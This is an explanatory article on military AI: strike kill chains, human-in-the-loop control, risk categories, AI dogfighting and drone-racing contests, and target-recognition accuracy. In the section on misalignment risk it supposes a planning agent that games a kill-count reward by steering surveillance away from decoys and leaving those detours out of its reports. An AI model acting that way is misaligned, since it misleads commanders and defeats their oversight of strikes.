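# Military systems assembled from narrow AI components: what they do, how they fail and what risks remain

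## What these systems are and how a strike is put together

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise vehicles in drone video, rank people as suspected fighters, fly aircraft and steer munitions. Most of these programs do one job each. Engineers and staff officers connect them, through data links and office routine, into larger systems that can find and destroy a target without a general-purpose AI agent running the whole process. Examples include Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people in Gaza as suspected militants; the Maven Smart System, a US platform from Palantir that puts sensor data and strike management on one screen; and Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, in which on-board image tracking steers the drone through the last part of its flight after an operator has chosen the target.

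Public debate about dangerous AI often concerns machines with aims of their own. Military systems assembled from narrow AI components also raise older worries about the people who use them, about mistakes, and about how quickly and how often a detection leads to the use of force.

### Basic terms

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, such as recognising vehicles in images, and cannot take on unrelated ones. Militaries have also begun to use components that can handle many kinds of task, namely large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes one such project, the Pentagon's Thunderforge, which brings AI agents into military planning. A strike system can therefore include a general-purpose component even if most of its parts are narrow.

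A decision support system is software that sorts information or proposes targets and actions for a person to approve. Such software dates from the 1970s, when it ran on hand-written decision trees. Developers now rely more on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large sets of examples. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish systems that flag information, systems that forecast events and systems that recommend an action, though one product may do all three.

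An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is nearly the same. States have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the American one depends on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Some writers therefore count landmines as autonomous weapons, although they contain no AI.

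The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target and the weapon only carries out the attack. The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single object, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear what that phrase covers. The same hardware can also change category. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air defence missile, whose operator decides on each engagement in manual mode, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without an operator's decision.

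### Why "superhuman" needs a measure

A superhuman component is a part that beats skilled people on a stated measure of speed, volume or accuracy. The word is misleading without the measure, because a component can beat people on one measure and do worse on another. Suppose an analyst sorts one image a minute and gets 95 per cent right, while a program sorts 1,000 a minute and gets 85 per cent right. The program is a thousand times faster but three times as likely to mislabel an image. In an hour the analyst makes about three mistakes and the program about 9,000. The program may still be a great help in picking out images for analysts to examine, but it would be a hazard as the only check before a strike.

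Officials tend to conflate measures such as speed and accuracy. In a remark quoted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Kathleen Hicks, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, claimed that AI could speed up commanders' decisions and also improve their quality and accuracy. The claim about speed can be tested by timing decisions, but testing the claim about accuracy requires a reliable record of what was at the aim point, which is seldom available in war. A component also doesn't need superior skill to have large effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that automating human abilities and running them at far greater scale and speed could yield results beyond what people accomplish.

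Training figures add to the confusion. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage, depending on the frame rate. The conversion is a little unfair, since stills picked for variety teach an algorithm more than consecutive film frames do, but neither figure measures how often the missile hits its target. Similarly, the program that beat a fighter pilot in the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials was better at simulated gun duels, but its score doesn't show whether another program can tell a tank from a tractor.

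### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. American doctrine names the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (The Lightning Press, *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*). The manual of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) lists the steps from find to engage in the same order. The sequence is part of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the regular plan, while deliberate targeting covers those that staff can schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones.

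Take an invented case. A truck-mounted rocket launcher fires from an orchard beside a village and drives off.

**Find.** Drones, satellites and radar produce far more data than analysts can review, so detection software flags signs such as the heat of a launch or a vehicle-shaped object leaving the trees. People decide where the sensors look, how strong a signal must be to trigger an alert, and which alerts deserve attention.

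**Identify.** An image classifier labels the object "rocket launcher" with a confidence score, and a fusion program matches it to an intercepted radio call. Doctrine calls this step "fix", and Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places positive identification of the target in it. An analyst has to judge whether the score is reliable in this setting, because a lorry carrying irrigation pipes may look much the same as a rocket launcher from above.

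**Track.** A tracking algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame and predicts where it will emerge after passing under a bridge. The person at the screen checks that the algorithm hasn't switched to the wrong vehicle and watches for civilians near the truck.

To help choose a weapon, optimisation software compares the aircraft and artillery within reach, proposes a munition and estimates the damage around the aim point. The estimate depends on inputs such as the number of people in the nearest house, and an officer must ask where that number came from and how old it is.

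**Approve.** Software can assemble the images, the score and the damage estimate into one file. The decision falls to a commander, often with a military lawyer's advice, and the law of war governs it through three rules that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets down:

- *Distinction*: attackers must tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and may aim only at the fighters and the military objects.
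- *Proportionality*: they may not attack if they expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions in attack*: they must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to break the other rules.

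The launcher is a lawful target under the rule of distinction. If it parks beside a full school, proportionality may forbid the strike, and the duty to take precautions may require the commander to wait until it moves away. There is no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, so proportionality in particular requires judgement. Blanchard and Bruun stress that people are responsible for these legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

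**Attack.** Guidance software steers the munition. While the data link holds, an operator may be able to divert it or abort the attack. If the commander had sent an autonomous weapon instead, it would have searched an area for objects that match a stored description of such launchers. People would have made their legal assessment before activating it, and the situation might have changed since then.

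**Assess.** A program compares images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage. Analysts decide whether the truck was a launcher, whether anyone else died, and whether to strike again. A mistake at this stage can leave all the earlier ones undetected.

Decision support can be used at each of these steps. An autonomous weapon operates only during the attack itself, where it also takes over identifying and selecting targets.

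### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. The difference matters when that person is distracted, overloaded or unsure, because doing nothing prevents the attack in the first case and lets it go ahead in the second. For this reason the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that an operator supervises and can override. Before the 2023 revision of American policy, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy did not require a human in the loop or use that popular phrase at all.

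The less time a person has to use an override, the less useful it is. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes the difference between supervised and unsupervised systems as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that selects targets and fires by itself once it is on, but that its commander can switch off. According to the entry, people monitor and react far more slowly than the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor.

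*Humanwashing* (2026) also objects to the loop metaphor itself. It traces the metaphor to control engineering, where a sensor drives an actuator, the effect returns to the sensor, and a human can join that circuit. It argues that decision systems have no such return path, so the metaphor conveys little about who controls what. This seems right for software that proposes targets, where an approving officer may never learn whether a recommendation was sound. The argument is less convincing for a supervised gun, since the operator can see it fire and stop it.

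Approval can also become a formality. In principle, decision-support software causes harm only indirectly, because a person must accept a false identification and act on it before anyone is killed. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) can together lead the officer to agree passively. The software then functions in practice as an autonomous weapon.

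### Why a criticism of one system may miss another

Wood and colleagues sort military AI into four broad groups. They call the result a loose taxonomy, since many products combine several techniques.

| Group | Examples | Typical worries |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Face recognition; analysis of intercepted speech; nomination of people or buildings as targets | False matches, biased data, deference to recommendations |
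| Autonomous targeting and engagement | Autonomy in the last stretch of flight; aircraft that plan a whole mission; swarms | Unreliable recognition, lost links, behaviour that operators cannot foresee |
| Process optimisation | Maintenance forecasts; aerial refuelling; wargames | Gaps in past data, strategies that nobody can explain |
| Military bureaucracy | Search tools for regulations; office chatbots | Altered legal terms, invented facts, poisoned training data |

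Their main argument is that a criticism of one kind of system need not apply to another. The face recognition software that Clearview AI offered Ukraine raises questions about false matches and about bias linked to people's appearance. Primer's program for transcribing and summarising Russian radio traffic raises few such questions, but it may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Maintenance software learns mostly from aircraft that survived, because the data from those that crash is often lost with them. A single rule about "AI bias" would fit none of these cases well.

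The argument is persuasive about single products but weaker about systems assembled from several. A mistranslated radio call can raise a suspect's score, the score can put him on a target list, and being on the list can lead to a drone searching for him. Wood and colleagues concede part of this in noting that intelligence software and target-nominating software may make identical mistakes, and that the difference in harm comes from how the output is used. For reasons of length, they also say little about the circumstances of use, though they hold that these usually matter more than the system does to whether a use is permissible. Judging a strike system therefore requires tracing errors from one component to the next as well as being precise about each component.

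### Four sources of harm

Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into misuse, mistakes, structural risks and misalignment, according to where the fault lies. They define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. A weapons developer may want exactly what the user wants, so in war *the operator's intent* is a better name for this category. For example, a governor might order his staff to find the homes of teachers from a restive minority and bomb them. Even if the software located every address correctly, its accuracy would make the crime worse.

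*Error* is harm that nobody intended. For example, a classifier that learned from summer images mistakes a snow-covered farm trailer for a launcher, and a tired officer approves the strike. Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. But they use "severe" to mean harm to humanity at large, and killing a family in a wrongly targeted house is far below that threshold. They also suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which an army that wants AI for strikes can hardly do.

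*Structural risk* comes from how a technology changes incentives and tempo, even when each system works as designed. Suppose two rival states each require a general's approval before their coastal batteries fire. One buys faster targeting software and cuts the general's time to decide from five minutes to one. The other, afraid of losing its batteries first, cuts it to thirty seconds. During a crisis, both systems correctly report that the other side is preparing to fire, and both generals approve before either government can telephone the other. Replacing one general or repairing one program would not remove the pressure to decide quickly. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds the same tension between human control and military doctrine, which seeks advantage in sensing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy. Faster decisions also allow more attacks in a short period, and, as Blanchard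 and Bruun point out, some of them will come before anyone has discovered that civilians are present.

*Misalignment risk* is the risk that an AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Suppose a planning agent is trained to score confirmed kills, and a kill counts as confirmed if no later image contradicts it. Once deployed, the agent routes surveillance flights away from the wreckage, which they would have shown to be wooden decoys, and leaves the detours out of its reports. A program that chooses its own sequence of actions has more room to behave this way than an image classifier, which has little because it only returns a label.

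A real incident may have more than one of these sources, as Shah and colleagues say of their own categories. For example, the officer who approved the strike on the trailer might have had only twenty seconds to decide because his headquarters had set a daily quota. Both the classifier's error and the quota would then have contributed to the strike, because the quota took away time in which he might have noticed the error.

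## Simulated dogfights, flight tests and drone races

In August 2020 a program from Heron Systems, a Maryland contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. Programs of this kind have since flown a real jet against a crewed one, and autonomous racing drones have beaten champion pilots on real courses. The scores from these contests mean little unless the reader knows the conditions of each one.

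### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and evaluated the entries. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's own account. DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The teams flew against APL's programs in November 2019 and January 2020, and against one another in an extra round in May 2020.

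The finals took three days in August. Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that the teams faced five APL opponents on the first day and played a round robin on the second. The top four advanced to a knockout round of 20-engagement matches. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron won the final against Lockheed Martin 16–4.

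Heron's program was then tested in five engagements against "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew with a virtual reality headset. The engagements began from neutral positions at different altitudes. The program mostly won at the merge, the moment when two fighters first pass each other, with very accurate gun attacks from the front. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth engagement, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but he lost that one too.

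Five rounds against one pilot is a small sample. A program that won only 55 per cent of such duels would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. A 5–0 score also doesn't distinguish strong programs from stronger ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's entry, which Heron had beaten so clearly, also won its match against a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0. Still, two different programs won every round against their human opponents, so luck is a poor explanation for the general result.

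### How an air-combat agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, to increase its total reward over a whole fight.

The Lockheed Martin paper shows what these terms meant in the trials. The state contained the agent's own position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. The actions were settings of the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, which the agent could change 50 times per simulated second. Reward came from damage. An opponent lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, ahead of the agent's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance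 of *d* feet the damage per second was

D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and nothing at 3,000.

An untrained agent rarely points its aircraft's nose that precisely, so it could fly for a long time without receiving any reward. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, a technique called reward shaping. With advice from fighter pilots, they rewarded the agent for turning towards the opponent or closing in from behind, and penalised it for flying too low or overshooting.

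They trained three policies with different mixtures of these rewards. One tried to settle in the zone behind the opponent where the opponent can't shake it off. The other two were "shooters", an aggressive one that went for the most damaging shots and a conservative one that tended to hold a scoring position. The shooters' rewards didn't depend on getting behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among the three ten times a second. Each of the three took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

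The training method, soft actor-critic, also rewards varied actions. It trains the agent to maximise the expected sum of r + αH over a fight, where r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy (roughly, the randomness) of the agent's choice of action, and α sets the weight given to H. The agent can settle on one action where that action earns a high reward, while it keeps trying alternatives elsewhere.

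Opponents came largely from self-play, in which an agent fights copies of itself. APL's training framework stores earlier versions of an agent and ranks them with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The newest version fights the stored ones, facing stronger versions more often. Once it wins a set share of its fights, the framework adds a copy of it to the store and repeats the process. DeMay and colleagues explain that training against several similarly skilled opponents keeps the agent from fitting its tactics to one of them. Lockheed Martin combined self-play with thirty other opponents, including imitations of rival teams' agents.

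According to the APL account, reward shaping often encourages behaviour that the designers did not intend, and it limits the search for tactics that they did not think of. The results could also depend on hardware. The same Lockheed Martin agent gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on a different model of graphics chip, and over a fight of up to 15,000 control steps these differences could grow large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off surplus decimals during training, but the problem shows that a test result may not carry over even to the same software on another chip.

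### What the simulator supplied

Guns were the only weapon, and the simulator deducted health for as long as the opponent stayed in the cone, without simulating any rounds. The score therefore measures how well an agent steers and points an aircraft at short range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes how combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main type of air combat. The trials did not test critical choices in that kind of combat, such as when to use the radar and when to launch a missile.

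The agent also received exact data about its opponent at every moment, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. A real pilot can lose sight of an enemy who passes behind the tail, and sensors give uncertain readings. APL tried to compensate by showing Banger the target's distance, relative altitude and closing speed in his headset. But he had to read those figures while flying, in a type of virtual cockpit that fighter pilots don't usually train in. Some of the agent's margin may therefore come from differences in how the two sides got their information, but we can't tell how much from the score.

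The lack of physical danger in the simulator matters most for the winning tactic, the frontal gun attack, in which two aircraft fly towards each other at great speed. A pilot who misjudges one in a real jet may die, but in the simulator the worst outcome was a lost round. The agents also had not learned safety guidelines, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). A human who flies by habits that keep people alive is at a disadvantage against a program without them. Lacking those habits might help an uncrewed aircraft in a real war, because its commander can accept its loss, but it doesn't show that the program flies better.

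Each fight lasted no more than five minutes and involved only two F-16s, so no second enemy could arrive and no friendly aircraft could get in the way.

### A real jet against a crewed one

The trials led up to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put such agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Heron's work went into the programme through Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021. AI agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying practice combat against a crewed F-16.

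Before the live flights, engineers had to teach the agents what the simulator had left out. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that they added structural limits. The programme changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The jets started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour is the closing speed, they were a little over one second apart.

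Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, and they switched between agents in flight to compare them. Kohler writes that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). He said the purpose was to show that the agents could be tested safely in air combat. The ratio alone would have been hard to interpret, because the X-62A began some engagements at a deliberate disadvantage. Hefron acknowledged gaps between simulated and real flights, and Col. James Valpiani, the head of the test pilot school, said some of the agents' behaviour differed from what the testers expected.

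The public evidence from 2023 shows that agents could manoeuvre close to another jet without a supervising safety pilot having to step in. That is a real achievement for machine learning in flight, but the evidence does not show that AI has beaten a human pilot in a live dogfight.

*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet. That September, engineers used the same aircraft to test a separate layer of software that holds a jet within set limits whatever the pilot commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success on all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. A human flew the aircraft in these tests, so the results are evidence only about the limiter.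 Such a limiter can reduce the danger from an agent that flies badly, but it cannot keep the agent from chasing the wrong aircraft.

### AI-flown fighters in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, tests of the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper. Tests have since begun to include real-world sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds other aircraft by their heat, and an AI agent used its live data to steer towards a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

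The agent no longer works from simulated target data, which removes part of the help it had in the AlphaDogfight simulator. But the source is a company announcement that gives the number of intercepts without a failure rate. The task was also much simpler than a dogfight because the agent only had to fly into a good position against one target aircraft the testers supplied.

Parallel tests that month used another supplier's agent on the X-62A and improved rules for keeping the aircraft within limits its users set. The aircraft will get a radar next, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

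*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that testing has also spread beyond this one aircraft, to several F-16s that the Air Force has modified so that AI agents can fly them. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as now routine for AI, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Incomplete information is likely to be the harder problem there, since the agents will have to act on what sensors can detect from far away.

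This work is intended for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024, the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand within a decade. It may choose among designs for the second batch this year, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. Officials have mentioned airstrikes and reconnaissance as possible missions, and dogfighting skill is only a small part of what either requires.

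### Drone racing

Drone races produce better public data than the fighter tests, because the drones are cheap and the organisers publish times. Human pilots fly by watching video from a camera on the drone.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that learned mainly in simulation, with corrections from real flights. Swift raced three champions head to head, including the world champions of two international leagues, and won several races against each. It flew with its own camera and motion sensors, but its developers had trained the corrections using a motion-capture system, a set of fixed instruments that track a drone's exact position.

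At the Abu Dhabi race of April 2025, outside organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and the course, and banned external positioning and precise measurement of the track. Each drone had one forward camera and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Delft University of Technology won the knockout against human pilots with a drone that reached about 100 kilometres per hour.

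The official results record no time for the human pilot in any of the three heats that the Delft drone flew against champions. In the final, they record no time for the drone either, so finishing time did not decide that heat. The drone's times were much faster than any its opponents set in other heats, but it won at least partly because the pilots failed to finish. The pressure of chasing a faster machine may have contributed to their failures.

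The newest races come from the University of Zurich, which also worked on Swift. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), an agent raced Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss champion, over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. These races used motion capture again, which gave the agent its own position during the race. The agent also observed the relative position and velocity of every rival, while Schaepper had only his video.

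| Race | How the AI drone located itself | AI's best time | Best time of the human opponents | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi knockout, 3 heats | Camera and motion sensors | 16.59 s | 19.71 s (in another heat) | AI recorded a time in 2 heats, its opponents in none |
| Zurich, alone on the course | Motion capture | 16.065 s | 17.109 s | Both finished every run |
| Zurich, one against one, 5 races | Motion capture | 16.280 s | 17.087 s | AI flew 100% of the distance on average, Schaepper 53% |
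| Zurich, three AI drones against one pilot, 4 races | Motion capture | 16.639 s | 25.776 s | AI 92%, Schaepper 58% |

On an empty course the AI was about 6 per cent faster than Schaepper, and both were perfectly reliable. Against rivals he crashed in many of the races, and Geles and colleagues observe that he took growing risks to catch up. So the agent's speed advantage was fairly small, and much of its advantage in actual races came from steadiness. The percentages are rough because there were only four or five races in each format.

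The agent's steadiness came from its training. In simulation, agents that had trained alone were the fastest over a lap but crashed most often. When four copies of one raced together, they all chose the same line and had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. Agents that had trained as a group of four avoided one another almost perfectly, but they had adapted to particular partners, and completion fell to about 60 per cent when the researchers raced each of them against copies of itself. Agents that had trained against a varied pool, including old versions and agents from other training methods, did best, but with eight drones on the course they completed only 56 per cent of the distance on average.

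The Delft drone had the same weakness in real life. It could not detect other drones, so in a race among four AI entries it flew into a competitor and came third. Flying faster also made it less reliable. The controller that won the solo time trial finished five of its seven flights, while the team's most dependable controller, which was roughly six seconds slower, finished 88 per cent of its 43 flights. Simulation predicted flight times well but crashes badly, because it did not model the errors that the drone's vision system made in real flight. A weapon designer who relies on such simulation will have a better idea of how fast the weapon flies than of how often it fails.

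These drones also rely on detailed advance information about their surroundings. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that champion-level systems like Swift and Delft's depend on accurately mapped tracks and rectangular gates of known size. Bahnam and colleagues concede that a human can adapt to a gate of another shape without training. A battlefield has no gates, and a drone attacking a vehicle there has to follow a target that moves and may be hidden.

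### What winning leaves untested

Contests can show that a component controls a machine faster or more precisely than skilled people do under known conditions. They can also show how dependable it is if the organisers publish crashes and failed runs. The flight tests add practical knowledge, such as how to load new software, limit its commands and take back control. According to Kohler, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says that every lesson applies to every task one could give an autonomous system. That is plausible for the test procedures but not for the agents' skills, since a change of racing partners undid some of them.

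DARPA chose dogfighting as a starting point partly because pilots must master basic manoeuvres before they move on to escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences. This sequence makes sense for people because they already have much of the other knowledge the harder missions require, without flight school having to teach it. They understand radio calls, know what an airliner looks like and can recognise when an order makes no sense. An agent that has learned to dogfight has none of this knowledge, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on the next mission.

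In a contest, the agent's opponent also has little time to study it. Banger had five rounds, and he lasted longest in the last. Over a long war, an enemy could examine wreckage, try decoys, jam sensors and look for situations that the training never covered. Self-play prepares an agent for opponents similar to its own past versions, which may not have used any of these tactics.

A dogfight begins late in the kill chain, after someone has found the other aircraft, established that it is hostile and decided to attack it. A drone race has no target. Neither contest tests recognition, which requires separate tests that use images of real objects and count the mistakes. They are even further from measuring the decision to attack. The AlphaDogfight agent received the other aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and health, and earned points for hitting that aircraft. It earned none for holding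 fire, so it would have treated an airliner in the opponent's place as a target too.

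## Tests of target recognition

The dogfighting agents received their opponent's position, but in most real strikes people or software must find and identify the target from images. The best-known public scores for such military software are from 2024 and cover Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. Human analysts identified about 84 per cent of objects correctly, and Maven's software about 60 per cent. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how a detector works and what the testers counted.

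### How a detector finds and labels an object

An image detector takes in a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a confidence score. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. A training algorithm compares the detector's boxes and labels with the human ones and adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the differences. After many rounds, the detector responds to edges, shapes and textures that tend to appear with each label. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on sand, the detector may partly rely on sand to identify tanks.

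Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth explained computer vision in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* by comparing it to the camera at an airport passport gate. He was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image work in 2023. The comparison conveys the basic idea, but a traveller stands still, faces the lens and wants the match to succeed. A detector used over a battlefield has to search a whole scene for an unknown number of objects. Their owners may be hiding them, and some are only a few pixels wide.

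The human labels also have to be right. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services did some of the early labelling. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote swear words on the images. Maven then hired companies to do the labelling, with mixed success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

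The confidence score measures how strongly an image matches the learned patterns. It can be read as the probability that the label is right only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about nine in ten detections scored 0.9 are correct. A detector can be well calibrated on one set of images and badly calibrated on another.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program performed very poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, developers had trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile seen from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.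 *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* adds that developers increasingly train such programs on artificial images because real pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce.

Users or developers normally set a threshold, and the software shows only detections that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both missed targets and false alarms, developers need a better detector or clearer images.

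### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall is the share of real targets that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets. A detector can have high recall and low precision, especially when targets are rare.

Suppose that 10,000 vehicles are on the roads of a region and 100 of them are rocket launchers. A detector flags 90 of the launchers, so its recall is 90 per cent. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 198 false alarms. Of the 288 flags, 90 are right, so precision is about 31 per cent. In general,

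precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate (the share of all vehicles that are launchers) and *f* is the share of other vehicles that the detector wrongly flags. Here *r* is 0.9, *b* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.02.

The same detector classified 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent. But a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, because only 1 per cent of the vehicles should be flagged.

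Small changes to this invented case have large effects:

| Case | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 90 of 100 | 198 | 90% | 31% |
| Stricter threshold | 60 of 100 | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| Launchers ten times as common | 900 of 1,000 | 180 | 90% | 83% |
| Camouflage halves the number found | 45 of 100 | 198 | 45% | 19% |
| Enemy adds 100 convincing decoys | 90 of 100 | 288 | 90% | 24% |

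In the original case, the detector cuts an analyst's search from 10,000 vehicles to 288 but misses ten launchers. If a weapon attacked every flagged vehicle, more than two-thirds of its strikes would hit something other than a launcher.

The base rate also explains why some American planners would accept weaker detectors at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays the argument that in a Pacific war, commercial ships would have had time to leave a given stretch of water. Commanders could then treat whatever remained as hostile, even if the software could not tell one ship from another. Precision would rise without any improvement in the detector, because fewer innocent vessels would be present to be flagged by mistake. The argument fails if a fishing boat has stayed behind, and Manson points out that American forces would also have to protect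 their own vessels from such weapons.

### Maven's published scores

The comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from Bloomberg. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) describes it as a test on tanks. Using several types of imagery, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports the same two main scores, but for "objects", and adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times, which repeated the figures during the 2026 war with Iran, attributes them to Pentagon data and puts Maven's score in bad weather or poor visibility below 30 per cent.

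None of these accounts explains what counted as a correct identification. The 60 per cent could be recall, meaning that Maven missed four tanks in ten, or precision, meaning that four in ten of the objects it flagged as tanks were something else. It could also be the share of correct labels in a set of pictures that each showed one vehicle, which would reveal little about false alarms in an empty landscape. The accounts also don't establish whether people and software worked on the same images. The gap between their scores is wide enough to suggest that trained people were more reliable at this task, but the figures can't be used to calculate how many wrong vehicles a force relying on Maven would attack.

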